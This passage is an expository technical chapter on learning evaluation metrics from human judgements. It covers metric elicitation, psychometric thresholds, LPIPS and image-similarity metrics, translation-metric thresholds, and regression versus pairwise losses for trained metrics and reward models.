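Regression needs many completed forms, while metric elicitation starts with none and selects questions for one person to answer. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) developed it for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Its example is a doctor who uses a program to detect cancer. The program can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, and the doctor has some sense of which is worse but doesn't know exactly how much worse. In each question, the doctor sees how often two classifiers make each kind of error and says which classifier is better. The method uses the answers to calculate how much worse the doctor considers one error than the other.

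In the simplest version, the doctor's metric is

score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

TN is the share of all patients the program correctly clears, TP is the share it correctly flags, and a is the unknown weight. Suppose the program puts a patient's chance of cancer at p. Flagging the patient scores (1 − a)p on average, and clearing the patient scores a(1 − p). Flagging is better when p is greater than a, so the best classifier for this doctor uses a as its threshold. We can therefore learn the weight by finding the threshold the doctor prefers. A threshold of 0.125 means that a missed cancer counts seven times as much as a false alarm, since 0.875/0.125 = 7.

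As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the doctor's score climbs to a single peak and then falls, which makes a quick search possible:

1. Take five evenly spaced thresholds, at first 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and work out the errors that each would produce.
2. Ask the doctor to compare each neighbouring pair, which takes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the range that must contain the peak. If the doctor prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, the peak is somewhere between 0 and 0.5.
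4. Repeat within that half until the range is narrow enough, and take its midpoint.

Five rounds, or 20 questions, narrow the range to about 0.03. In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, Hiranandani (2021) notes that three questions per round are enough, which reduces the total to 15. Each further round halves the range, and Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better. If the doctor's true metric is curved, the search still finds the doctor's favourite classifier under fairly general conditions, but the weights describe the trade-off only near that classifier. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) later dealt with curved metrics directly. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) added money and delay to the trade-off and tested their method on synthetic data.

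The theory assumes that the doctor can answer wrongly only when the two classifiers' true scores differ by less than some small amount. Under this assumption, the error in the weights grows at most with the square root of that amount. The assumption is optimistic, because people also misread easy questions. A careless answer in the first round can eliminate the half of the search range that contains the right weight, and the search never returns to it.

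When data are limited, the search can miss the true weights even if the answers are good. Hiranandani and colleagues ran the search with simulated users on a breast cancer dataset of 569 cases. The search missed the true weights 79% of the time at the strictest tolerance and between 7% and 43% of the time at the loosest, depending on the settings of the underlying model. A dataset this small produces only a limited number of distinct classifiers, and the search can get stuck on the nearest one. On a dataset of 19,020 cases, the search failed at most 7% of the time at the loosest tolerance.

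### Can people answer these questions?

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the method on ten people aged 25 to 28 with graduate education. The participants saw charts of the errors that two cancer detection systems would make among 100 patients, and chose the system they would want their doctor to use. They then answered 15 more questions about random pairs. The weights from the search predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's answers, and at least 87% for nine of the ten.

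The study had no baseline, so these figures may be less impressive than they look. According to the thesis, which describes the same experiment in more detail, the random pairs came from a circle of possible results. In about half of such pairs, one system is better on both kinds of error, and any sensible metric would choose it. Plain accuracy, which treats both errors alike, should pick the same system about 80% of the time as a person who counts a missed cancer as seven times worse than a false alarm. With only 15 questions per person, the study can't show convincingly that the personal weights do better than plain accuracy.

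The interviews afterwards are more informative. All ten participants knew that missing a cancer was worse, but none could say with confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to compare two systems than to name a figure, which supports the basic idea of the method. They also took longer over close pairs, which is consistent with the noise model. Some wanted to know more about the consequences, such as the cost and side effects of unnecessary treatment. The weights that the search found treated a missed cancer as anywhere from about 2 to about 31 times as bad as a false alarm. This spread may partly reflect what each participant imagined would happen to the patients, as well as lasting differences between raters.

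*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) recruited 1,100 online workers and kept 837, after dropping 189 for failing attention checks and others for incomplete, contradictory or suspicious answers. Each worker made 20 choices, each between two imaginary programs that predict which job applicants an employer will hire. The workers saw ten applicants and each program's predictions for them, so they didn't have to interpret error rates. The study then scored each program by a weighted sum of seven measures of accuracy and fairness, and fitted the weights to each worker's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula.

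Each worker's seven weights are likely to be very rough, because they are estimated from only twenty choices. The two programs in each question differed on only two of the ten applicants, and several of the measures overlap, so a worker who cares about accuracy will often make the same choice as one who cares about precision. Hiranandani's search needs about twenty answers to find a single weight, even though it picks each question to be as informative as possible.

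## How can we learn how small a difference people notice?

The office manager who scored rooms by their distance from 21°C didn't know how far the temperature can drift before people notice. Psychologists have measured limits like this since the nineteenth century, and researchers who build metrics borrow their methods.

### From answers to a just noticeable difference

Suppose the manager asks people to walk from a room at 21° into a warmer one and say whether they feel a difference. A separate group of 100 people tries each of five gaps:

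| Gap | 0.5° | 1.0° | 1.5° | 2.0° | 2.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt a difference | 8 | 22 | 50 | 78 | 92 |
| Fitted curve | 7.8 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 77.5 | 92.2 |

A psychometric function is the curve that links the size of a difference to the share of people who detect it. It is usually S-shaped, because hardly anyone notices a tiny difference and nearly everyone notices a large one. A common choice is the logistic curve:

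F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − m)))

Here m is the gap that half the people detect, and b sets how steep the curve is. If k of the n people at gap x felt a difference, the best m and b are those that maximise

Σ [k ln F(x) + (n − k) ln(1 − F(x))]

At the maximum, the curve predicts 250 "yes" answers in total, the same number the experiment produced. The totals also match when each "yes" is weighted by its gap. These two conditions give m = 1.5 and b = 2.48.

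The just noticeable difference (JND) is the gap that people detect at a chosen rate. For a rate of 75%, b(x − m) must equal ln(0.75/0.25), so

x = 1.5 + ln 3 / 2.48 ≈ 1.94°

With 500 answers, the margin of error is about 0.12° either way. The curve implies that only about 5% of people would feel the 0.3° difference that lowered a room's score by 30 points.

This calculation assumes that nobody reports a difference that isn't there. Suppose that 10% of people say "yes" even when both rooms are at 21°. If g is this guessing rate, the share who say "yes" is P = F + g(1 − F), and solving for the share who really detect the gap gives

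F = (P − g) / (1 − g)

Detection by 75% then corresponds to 77.5% saying "yes". The correction is larger if people must name the warmer of two rooms, because people who feel no difference are still right half the time. Here g = 0.5, so detection by 75% corresponds to 87.5% correct answers. The gap that gives 75% correct answers is 1.5°, which only half the people detect, instead of the 1.94° that 75% detect. Many experiments define the JND by 75% correct answers, so two published JNDs are comparable only if the task and the rate are the same.

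A crowd's curve can be shallow because each person is unsure over a wide range, or because each person has a sharp limit but the limits vary from person to person. As in translation rating, we can tell these causes apart by collecting repeated answers from the same people.

### The study behind LPIPS

A picture can change in too many ways for researchers to measure how small a difference people notice in each. Instead, they look for a measure of distance between pictures that grows with the visible difference. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel doesn't provide one, because blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal but its pixel values only a little. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced a learned alternative, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity).

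The researchers cut patches of 64 by 64 pixels from photographs and distorted them in 425 ways. Some distortions were ordinary, such as blur, noise, shifts and JPEG compression, and others came from neural networks that reconstructed the patches imperfectly. They also collected the outputs of real programs that enlarge, deblur or colour pictures or create missing video frames. They chose small patches partly so that raters would judge low-level appearance, because people shown whole photographs tend to compare what the pictures show.

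In the main test, a rater saw an original patch and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, made about 484,000 such choices, spending roughly three seconds on each. The researchers collected only two choices per example for training and five for testing, so that they could cover more patches and distortions. They also included comparisons with obvious answers, and about 90% of the workers got at least 14 of 15 of these right.

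Zhang and colleagues worried that raters in this test could decide for themselves whether colour, shape or sharpness matters most, so they ran a second test with a correct answer. A rater saw two patches for one second each, separated by a 250-millisecond gap, and said whether they were the same. The researchers used 4,800 patches with ordinary distortions and 4,800 with neural-network distortions. Raters judged each one three times, adding 28,800 judgements to the 484,000.

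Each person judged 160 test pairs and 40 control pairs. In 32 of the controls the two patches were identical, and in the other eight one patch had heavy noise. People called 70.4% of the controls "same", although 80% were identical. If they noticed the noise every time, they must have called about 12% of the identical pairs different, which is a guessing rate like the one in the temperature example.

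This test shows which pairs people tend to confuse, and a good metric should give those pairs the smallest distances. It doesn't produce a psychometric function for each distortion, because each patch appeared at only one level of distortion and three answers are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### How LPIPS computes a distance

LPIPS starts from a network that has already learned another task, such as naming the objects in photographs. Both patches go through the network. At each location in each layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one for each feature (or channel) that it responds to. LPIPS compares the two lists as follows:

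d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗₕᵥ − y₀ₗₕᵥ)‖²

In this formula, y and y₀ are the two patches' feature lists, scaled to length 1, at row h and column v of layer l. The layer has Hₗ rows and Wₗ columns, and wₗ holds one weight per feature. Suppose that at a single location with two features, the original patch gives (3, 4) and the distorted patch gives (4, 3). Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each feature differs by 0.2, so with weights of 1 the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second feature's weight is zero, the distance falls to 0.04. A patch that gives (6, 8) is at distance zero from the original, because scaling removes the overall strength of the response.

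To learn the weights, the researchers computed the distance from the original to each of the two distorted versions. A small helper network turned these distances into a predicted chance that a rater would choose the second version. Training adjusted the weights and the helper network to bring this prediction closer to the raters' choices, with a target of one half when the two raters disagreed. The researchers reset any negative weight to zero, since a bigger difference in some feature shouldn't make two patches count as more alike. They also tried requiring a constant margin between the two distances, but this worked less well. A constant margin treats easy and hard comparisons alike, whereas the helper network can learn how the odds change with the distances.

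The table shows how often each method's choice matched that of a randomly chosen rater. AlexNet is one of the object-recognition networks they used.

| Method | Study's own distortions | Outputs of real programs | Average over six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
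| AlexNet, learned weights | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, fully retrained | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
| Another rater | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

The last row comes from p² + (1 − p)², the chance that two raters agree when a share p prefers one version. Most of the improvement over pixel distance came from features that AlexNet had learned without similarity judgements. Learning the weights from about 300,000 human choices added less than one point on average. Retraining the whole network on those choices improved its results on the study's own distortions but worsened them on real programs, which suggests that the network had partly fitted to those distortions.

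Methods that did well on the choice test also did well on the same-or-different test, and their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.93. This is good evidence that people's choices reflect visible differences and not just personal preferences about what matters. But both tests check only the order of the distances, so they don't show how large an LPIPS distance must be before people see a difference.

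### Image-similarity metrics in 2026

*A new Image Similarity Metric* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) calls the older formulas PSNR and SSIM the de facto standards. PSNR is a rescaled pixel distance, and SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Their rank correlations with the same-or-different votes from the LPIPS study were 0.390 for PSNR and 0.365 for SSIM, compared with 0.633 for LPIPS and 0.649 for DISTS, a later metric that also compares textures.

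The best results on some tests now come from a metric whose weights involve no human judgements. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) takes early features from a vision network and keeps those whose changes most affect the network's final output. Across four standard collections of distorted pictures, its average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.926, compared with 0.915 for VSI, a hand-designed formula from 2014, 0.900 for DISTS and 0.802 for one version of LPIPS. However, the researchers did use human ratings to choose among 245 configurations of JLD.

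The metrics ranked differently on outputs from image-restoration programs and generators. DreamSim, which learned from human choices between synthetic images, reached 0.759, JLD 0.624 and VSI only 0.450. Human training data therefore still seem useful for newer kinds of image. Saini and colleagues also found that doubling the resolution cut DISTS's correlation on one collection from 0.815 to 0.717, which they attribute to DISTS being fitted to human judgements. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for the raw features behind JLD, which involve no human data, also fell, from 0.784 to 0.656. With JLD's selection of features, the correlation barely changed.

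Another weakness of these metrics is that they give two pictures the same distance whichever aspect people are comparing. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) collected over a million votes on which of three pictures was the odd one out in a named aspect, such as colour, pose or lighting. Two raters agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. LPIPS matched 46.2% of votes, DreamSim 50.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the named aspect, 58.4%. A vision-language model that the researchers trained on these votes came within 2.8 points of the agreement between raters, but fell 10 points short on outputs from 17 programs it hadn't seen in training.

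These studies don't show that twice the distance looks like twice the change, because raters say which picture is closer, "never by how much" (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026, *UniSlider*). Serrano-Lozano and colleagues were building an editing slider on which every step should look equally large, so they needed a metric on which equal increases in distance look equal. They edited 15 scenes at four strengths, collected 538 judgements of which edit changed the picture more, and turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. For every metric they tried, the ordinary correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, was within 0.01 of the rank correlation.

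They conclude that the distances grow almost in proportion to perceived change. This is encouraging, but the test is coarse. With four points, distances whose last step is twice as large as the others still have a correlation of 0.98 with evenly spaced ones. The edits also ranged from subtle to very strong, so the test provides little evidence about changes people can barely see.

### Using the number of votes

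Plain agreement gives a metric 60% credit for matching three raters out of five, and the same credit for matching 60 out of 100. The larger vote is much better evidence that opinion is divided. Hepburn, Santos-Rodgriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, use this information by treating each judgement as a draw with some chance P of favouring version A. If M raters judge a comparison, the probability that exactly n choose A is

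Pr(n) = [M! / (n!(M − n)!)] Pⁿ(1 − P)ᴹ⁻ⁿ

Suppose one metric's distances imply a probability of P = 0.9 that a rater will choose A, and another's imply P = 0.6. Plain agreement scores the two equally because both favour A. Scoring each metric by the probability it gives to the actual vote count also rewards it for predicting how one-sided the vote will be. If three of five raters choose A, the first metric gives that result a probability of 0.07 and the second gives it 0.35. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the first gives less than one in a trillion and the second gives 0.08. If all five raters choose A, the first metric does better, with 0.59 against 0.08.

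The method first converts a metric's distances into probabilities. It rescales the two distances for each comparison so that they spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then estimates P at each point by averaging the votes on comparisons with similar distances, giving the closest ones the most weight. The result is a psychometric function with two inputs, which shows how quickly votes become one-sided as the difference between the two distances grows. A comparison with five votes counts as five comparisons with one vote each, so the method can handle data in which the number of raters varies.

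Hepburn and colleagues fitted these curves to the LPIPS training data and tested them on the examples with five votes. LPIPS and PIM, a metric that learned from video without human labels, agreed with the human votes almost equally often, at 69.4% and 69.3%. LPIPS was slightly better at predicting how the five votes split, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1.490 compared with 1.522 for PIM (lower is better). However, LPIPS had the advantage of being fitted to votes from the same dataset.

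For pixel distance, the figure was 1.889. This means pixel distance gave the observed split a typical probability (geometric mean) of about 15%, compared with 23% for LPIPS. Treating all six possible splits as equally likely would have given 17%. Pixel distance probably did worse than that because it assigns the same P to pairs with similar pixel distances, even though those pairs can look very different to people.

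### How large must a gap between translation systems be?

People who compare translation systems need a similar threshold for scores. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar, Federmann and Post, 2024) estimates such thresholds from ToShip23, a private Microsoft dataset of human evaluations covering 6,530 system pairs and 94 languages.

For each metric, they sorted the pairs by the gap between the two systems' scores. At each size of gap, they took the nearest 300 pairs and counted how often the metric and the human ratings favoured the same system. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

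f(x) = φ₁ / (1 + exp(−φ₂x))

Here x is the gap, φ₂ sets how fast accuracy rises, and φ₁ is the highest accuracy possible, because some metrics don't match human judgements even when the gap is large. The table gives the gap needed for four levels of agreement. BLEU and chrF count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with a reference translation. The other metrics were trained on human judgements, and CometKiwi-22 needs no reference.

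| Metric | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never | never |
| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | never |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 | 2.44 |
| COMET-22 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 | 2.74 |

A gain of one point is therefore strong evidence on CometKiwi-22 and weak evidence on BLEU. These thresholds aren't JNDs, though. The 90% column shows the gap at which human evaluation favours the same system as the metric in nine out of ten pairs, not the gap that nine out of ten readers notice. Human rankings of close systems are also noisy, so some of the disagreement at small gaps comes from the rankings rather than the metric. The researchers picked the curve because it looked right, and it is unreliable near zero. With no gap, it gives an accuracy of half the ceiling, which for most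 metrics is below the 50% expected by chance.

Researchers often report a p-value instead, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the systems were equal. It depends heavily on the size of the test set. Suppose system A leads by 0.1 points on CometKiwi-22, and the lead varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 5. The test statistic is the lead divided by its standard error, or 0.1 × √n / 5. With 500 segments, the statistic is 0.45 and the p-value is about 0.65. With 50,000 segments, the statistic is 4.5 and the p-value is below 0.00001. The lead is 0.1 points in both cases, and according to the thresholds, people would favour A in only about 56% of such cases.

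When the researchers drew test sets of different sizes from WMT's 2023 data, they confirmed this pattern: as the sets grew, the average gap stayed about the same while the p-value fell. The researchers still recommend significance tests, especially for small gaps, because a lead on a small test set may be due to chance. The gap also has a weakness, since adding harder segments can change it.

### Do the thresholds hold for current systems?

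The thresholds are averages over many situations, some of which differ greatly. A difference of 2 BLEU points matches human preference about 90% of the time when a developer compares a system with its own improved version, but only about 55% of the time when the systems are unrelated. CometKiwi-22 was much less affected by whether the systems were related. On 1,414 system pairs from WMT's 2022 and 2023 contests, the thresholds predicted the general trend but underestimated COMET-22 and overestimated an older reference-free metric.

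The metrics' accuracy was already falling by the time of the study. CometKiwi-22 agreed with people on 84.3% of the pairs from 2019–21 but only 74.5% of those from 2022–23, and BLEU fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. This may be because newer systems are closer in quality, but the test material and the rating protocol had also changed. Almost none of the systems used LLMs, and the researchers warn that metrics may behave differently on LLM translations. *MQM-APE* (2024), a study of LLM-based translation evaluators, still adopted the 95% thresholds for CometKiwi-22 and BLEURT-20 to decide which translation improvements to trust.

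A small recent experiment shows how uncertain a single threshold can be. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) had people compare a retrained translation model's output with the original model's on about 50 sentences per language. In traditional Chinese, the retrained model gained 3.94 points on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, and people preferred it by 68% to 8%. In Bengali, it gained 1.98 points, which would correspond to more than 80% agreement under the chrF thresholds, but people chose the retrained model 20% of the time and the original 31%, and the rest were ties.

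Only 23 of the Bengali votes weren't ties, which is too few to show that the new version was worse, and a single case can't refute an average. Setting thresholds for current systems would require many recent human comparisons. The 2024 method uses 300 system pairs for each point on the curve, but WMT's 2023 contest produced only 249 pairs with MQM scores.

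## How is a metric trained on many thousands of judgements?

LPIPS learned little more than one weight for each feature of an existing network. For newer metrics, developers usually adjust the whole network. They take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the model until that number agrees with people's judgements. Training changes the model's settings in small steps to reduce the loss, a formula for how badly an output fits a judgement.

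### Two losses

If raters gave scores, the usual loss is the squared error. With s for the metric's score and h for the human one,

L = (s − h)²

A metric can be trained by regression, with the squared difference between its prediction and the rater's score as the loss. If a rater gave a translation 80, a prediction of 70 has a loss of 100 and a prediction of 50 has a loss of 900. When raters disagree about a translation, the average of their scores is the prediction with the lowest total loss, so ratings of 60, 70 and 95 train the metric to predict a score closer to 75.

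If raters chose between two outputs, there is no h to predict. The pairwise loss uses only the choice. When a rater prefers A to B,

L = −log σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again. The term σ(s_A − s_B) is the predicted chance of a vote for A, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that chance. On its own, the Bradley–Terry model needs votes on every item it scores. Here a network computes the score from the output's content, so it can also score outputs nobody has judged.

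Suppose the metric gives A 2.0 and B 0.5. It then predicts a σ(1.5) = 0.82 chance that the rater chose A and a σ(−1.5) = 0.18 chance that the rater chose B. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. The slope of the loss is 0.82 for the wrong prediction, compared with 0.18 for the right one, so the correction is about four and a half times as strong.

The loss is meant only to make the preferred output score higher, but it never reaches zero. When the preferred output already scores higher, widening the gap from 1.5 to 3 still reduces the loss from 0.20 to 0.05. Split votes limit the gap, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

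### Regression on two kinds of score

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric that Google trained by regression. The researchers started from Gemma 3 12B, an open language model with 12 billion adjustable settings. Such a model normally processes text from left to right, so they converted it into an encoder, in which each word's representation can depend on the whole text. The metric averages the encoder's outputs for all the words into one list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score.

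Juraska and colleagues trained their metric on data from WMT. Raters, most of them non-experts, had scored translations from 0 to 100 in nearly 50 language pairs. Professional translators had produced more detailed MQM scores, but for only seven pairs. The team trained the metric in two stages to get the breadth of the 0–100 ratings and the precision of the MQM scores.

The first stage used only the ratings, z-normalised to remove differences in raters' harshness. The researchers combined the normalised ratings for each segment and clipped the result to between −1 and 1. A translation rated three standard deviations below average then counts the same as one rated one standard deviation below, so a few extreme ratings can't dominate the squared error.

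Normalised ratings show how a translation compares with others that the same person rated, but the finished metric has to predict actual scores. The second stage therefore used raw ratings, mixed in equal parts with MQM scores. The researchers converted the ratings to MQM's scale, on which a rating of 80 out of 100 would become a penalty of 5 out of 25. The two kinds of score still follow different distributions, so the researchers labelled each input with the kind of score to predict. They labelled the ratings "ESA" because these resemble ESA scores, and the only ESA data then available, from 2024, were needed for testing.

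WMT's systems rarely leave out half the source or produce a fluent sentence unrelated to it, so the researchers added artificial translations with these faults to the data. They also put the names of the languages and dialects in the input, because the metric might otherwise treat a translation between two Arabic dialects as untranslated text.

The table compares training recipes on WMT's 2024 data. The segment columns show how often the metric ranked two translations in the same order as people did, and the system columns show a similar measure for whole systems.

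| Training data | Segments: English–German (MQM) | Segments: nine pairs (ESA) | Systems: English–Spanish (MQM) | Systems: nine pairs (ESA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 50.4% | 54.7% | 82.1% | 87.7% |
| MQM only | 54.7% | 54.2% | 78.6% | 86.5% |
| Both, in one stage | 54.7% | 54.9% | 78.9% | 87.8% |
| Ratings, then MQM | 55.4% | 55.0% | 78.1% | 85.7% |
| Ratings, then both | 55.7% | 55.1% | 77.9% | 87.1% |

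The final recipe was the best for single segments. Using only MQM data in the last stage reduced system-level agreement with ESA scores, probably because the model lost some of what it had learned from the ratings. Mixing the ratings back in recovered most of the loss, but the simpler one-stage mixture was slightly better on that measure, and training on ratings alone was four points better for English–Spanish systems. The researchers ran each recipe only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

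### Learning from pairs of translations

Tan and Monz (2025) argue in *ReMedy* that human scores are too inconsistent for regression. They note that even in WMT's MQM data, Kendall's tau between raters is typically between 0.2 and 0.45. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average.

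ReMedy therefore learns from pairs of translations of the same source text. Tan and Monz built these pairs from existing scores, treating the higher-scoring translation as the preferred one if the gap was large enough. They required a gap of 25 points for ratings from 0 to 100, but only 0.1 for MQM, where even a punctuation error can matter.

Converting scores into pairs doesn't remove all the noise. If two people rate equally good translations, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 15.6, the difference between their ratings has a standard deviation of about 22. Assuming normally distributed errors, the ratings would differ by 25 points or more about a quarter of the time, and each time a false preference would enter the training data. There would be fewer false preferences if the same person rated both translations, because that person's general harshness would cancel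 out.

Training on pairs of translations makes it easier to combine data. WMT's archive holds rankings from 2008 to 2015, ratings from 2016 to 2022, MQM scores from 2020 to 2024 and ESA scores from 2025. Regression needs a common scale or a label like the one in MetricX-25, and it can't use the rankings directly. The pairwise loss can use all four kinds of judgement, as long as both translations in a pair were judged under the same protocol. ReMedy's training data start in 2017, so they don't include the rankings.

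ReMedy changes the basic loss in two ways. It subtracts a margin m, which grows with the difference between the human scores:

L = −log σ(s_A − s_B − m)

With a margin of 1, the correct prediction from the earlier example has a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.20. The metric therefore has to separate a good translation from a terrible one by more than it separates two similar ones. The other change is a penalty on scores below −3 or above 3. A score of 5 is 2 above the limit, so with a weight of 0.1 its penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4.

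This penalty proved essential. The table shows how a version built on Google's Gemma 2 2B performed on WMT's 2022 MQM data as Tan and Monz added each part.

| Version | System accuracy | Segment accuracy | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss alone | 79.6% | 52.2% | 17.18 | 5.37 |
| With range penalty | 90.9% | 54.9% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| With margin as well | 89.8% | 55.2% | 1.93 | 0.63 |
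| With rescaling as well | 90.5% | 55.9% | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Without the penalty, scores kept rising during training. Tan and Monz attribute this to higher scores reducing the loss, but that can't be the whole reason, because raising both scores in a pair equally leaves the loss unchanged. The loss probably rewarded wider gaps between the two scores, and nothing kept the average from drifting. The margin slightly improved results for segments and slightly worsened them for systems. The rescaling converts scores to a range from 0 to 1 and spreads them out so that good translations don't all end up near 1.

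### Is pairwise training better than regression?

Tan and Monz compared a small version of ReMedy with COMET-22, a regression metric built on the same language model, XLM-R. On WMT's 2022 MQM data, ReMedy ranked 85.8% of system pairs correctly and COMET-22 82.8%. For segments, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. On that year's crowd ratings, however, ReMedy led by only 0.2 points on both measures. If its advantage comes from coping with noise, we might expect a larger gain on crowd ratings, although noise in the test ratings can also hide an improvement. Besides using different losses, the metrics process their input differently, as COMET-22 represents the source, translation and reference separately, while ReMedy processes them as one text.

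The largest version of ReMedy, with 9 billion parameters, usually beat the strongest regression metrics in the comparison. The figures below are averages of system and segment accuracy.

| Test data | ReMedy-9B | Best regression metric |
|---|---|---|
| WMT22, MQM | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| WMT22, crowd ratings | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| WMT23, all | 75.5% | 73.6% |
| WMT24, MQM | 73.3% | 72.1% |
| WMT24, ESA | 69.3% | 71.4% |

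The ESA result is worrying because WMT now relies mainly on ESA. ReMedy fell furthest behind on English–Hindi and English–Icelandic, and Tan and Monz suspect that Gemma 2 was trained on too little text in these languages. The regression metrics were built on other models, so the table can't show how much of any difference comes from the loss function. With the pairwise loss alone, ReMedy scored only 79.6% at the system level in the ablation, below COMET-22, even though COMET-22 was built on a smaller model.

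*PEAR* (2026) takes the source text and two translations together and predicts the difference between the translations' human scores. A prediction of +3 means that the first translation is three points better. ReMedy also trains on pairs, but it scores each translation separately. The saliency metric from 2018 also learned differences, but from two separate passes through the network, whereas in PEAR the representation of one translation can depend on the other.

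PEAR is trained by a form of regression, because its target is a number. It uses the Huber loss, which is half the square of the error up to a limit, here 4.5 points, and grows linearly beyond it. An error of 2 points gives a loss of 2, and an error of 20 points gives about 80 instead of 200, so one badly mistaken human score has less influence. A second term penalises the model if swapping the translations doesn't reverse the sign of the score. If A against B gives +3 and B against A gives −2, the sum is 1 instead of zero, and the penalty is proportional to the square of that sum.

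For comparison, the researchers trained metrics that score one translation at a time, using the same data and starting model as PEAR. On WMT's 2024 MQM data, the smaller PEAR averaged 69.4% over systems and segments, compared with 68.6% for the single-translation metric of the same size. For models about six times as large, the averages were 69.8% and 69.0%. The improvement is small, at 0.8 points for both sizes, but the smaller PEAR still did better than the larger single-translation metric. Without the penalty for swapping, PEAR's average fell to 68.9%, so much of the gain depends on that term.

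Comparing twenty systems in pairs takes 190 comparisons, and PEAR's scores don't fit perfectly on one scale. The score for A against C differed from the sum of the scores for A against B and B against C by an average of 19% of a typical score. The researchers found that they could instead make just 20 comparisons, one between each system and a fixed translation, even when the fixed translation came from a very poor system.

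Training on translation judgements no longer guarantees an advantage over prompting a general model. *Hy-MT3* reports WMT26 results in which Gemini 3.6 Flash, used as an LLM judge, had an average agreement of 0.830 with human scores across segments and systems. COMET-22 reached 0.736 and xCOMET, a larger trained metric, reached 0.681. Both scored below chrF, an untrained metric, at 0.746. COMET-22 and xCOMET were trained on older translations, so the result doesn't show how a metric trained on recent ones would do.

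### Five million votes on images

Arena also lets visitors compare pictures that two image generators make from the same prompt. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used these votes to train a reward model, which they later used to improve image generators. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that accepts both text and pictures. The reward model scores one picture at a time, given the prompt, and the pairwise loss compares the two pictures' scores. They couldn't use regression to ratings because visitors vote without giving scores.

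The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. This variety matters because a metric trained on a few generators may learn to recognise features typical of their output instead of quality.

Before training, Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. If 90% of attentive voters prefer one picture but a fifth of all votes are random, the observed share falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and the score gap that best fits the votes shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. Random votes make clear preferences look weaker, but they don't reverse the order. Poor prompts are a separate problem, because even an attentive voter can't say much about quality if the prompt makes no sense.

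The researchers also altered every training picture slightly, changing brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% in either direction, shifting the hue a little, and adding faint random noise to each pixel. If popular generators happened to produce slightly brighter pictures, a metric could predict many votes from brightness alone. Random changes make such small cues unreliable while leaving the content and composition intact. They would hardly disguise a larger bias, such as the preferred pictures being consistently 20% brighter.

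Training went through the data only once, which gave the model less opportunity to memorise individual pairs than repeated passes would have. One pass over a few thousand votes might teach a model too little, but this dataset had millions.

Ban and colleagues measured indirectly how much more votes help. They took versions of the reward model from different points in its training, used each to improve the same image generator, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the resulting images with the original generator's. The improved generator won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had trained on 10,000 vote pairs, 60.7% at 100,000, 61.1% at 500,000 and 64.2% at the full 5.6 million. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 pairs. The differences are uncertain because the researchers ran each experiment only once and used another AI model as the judge.

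### What each loss discards

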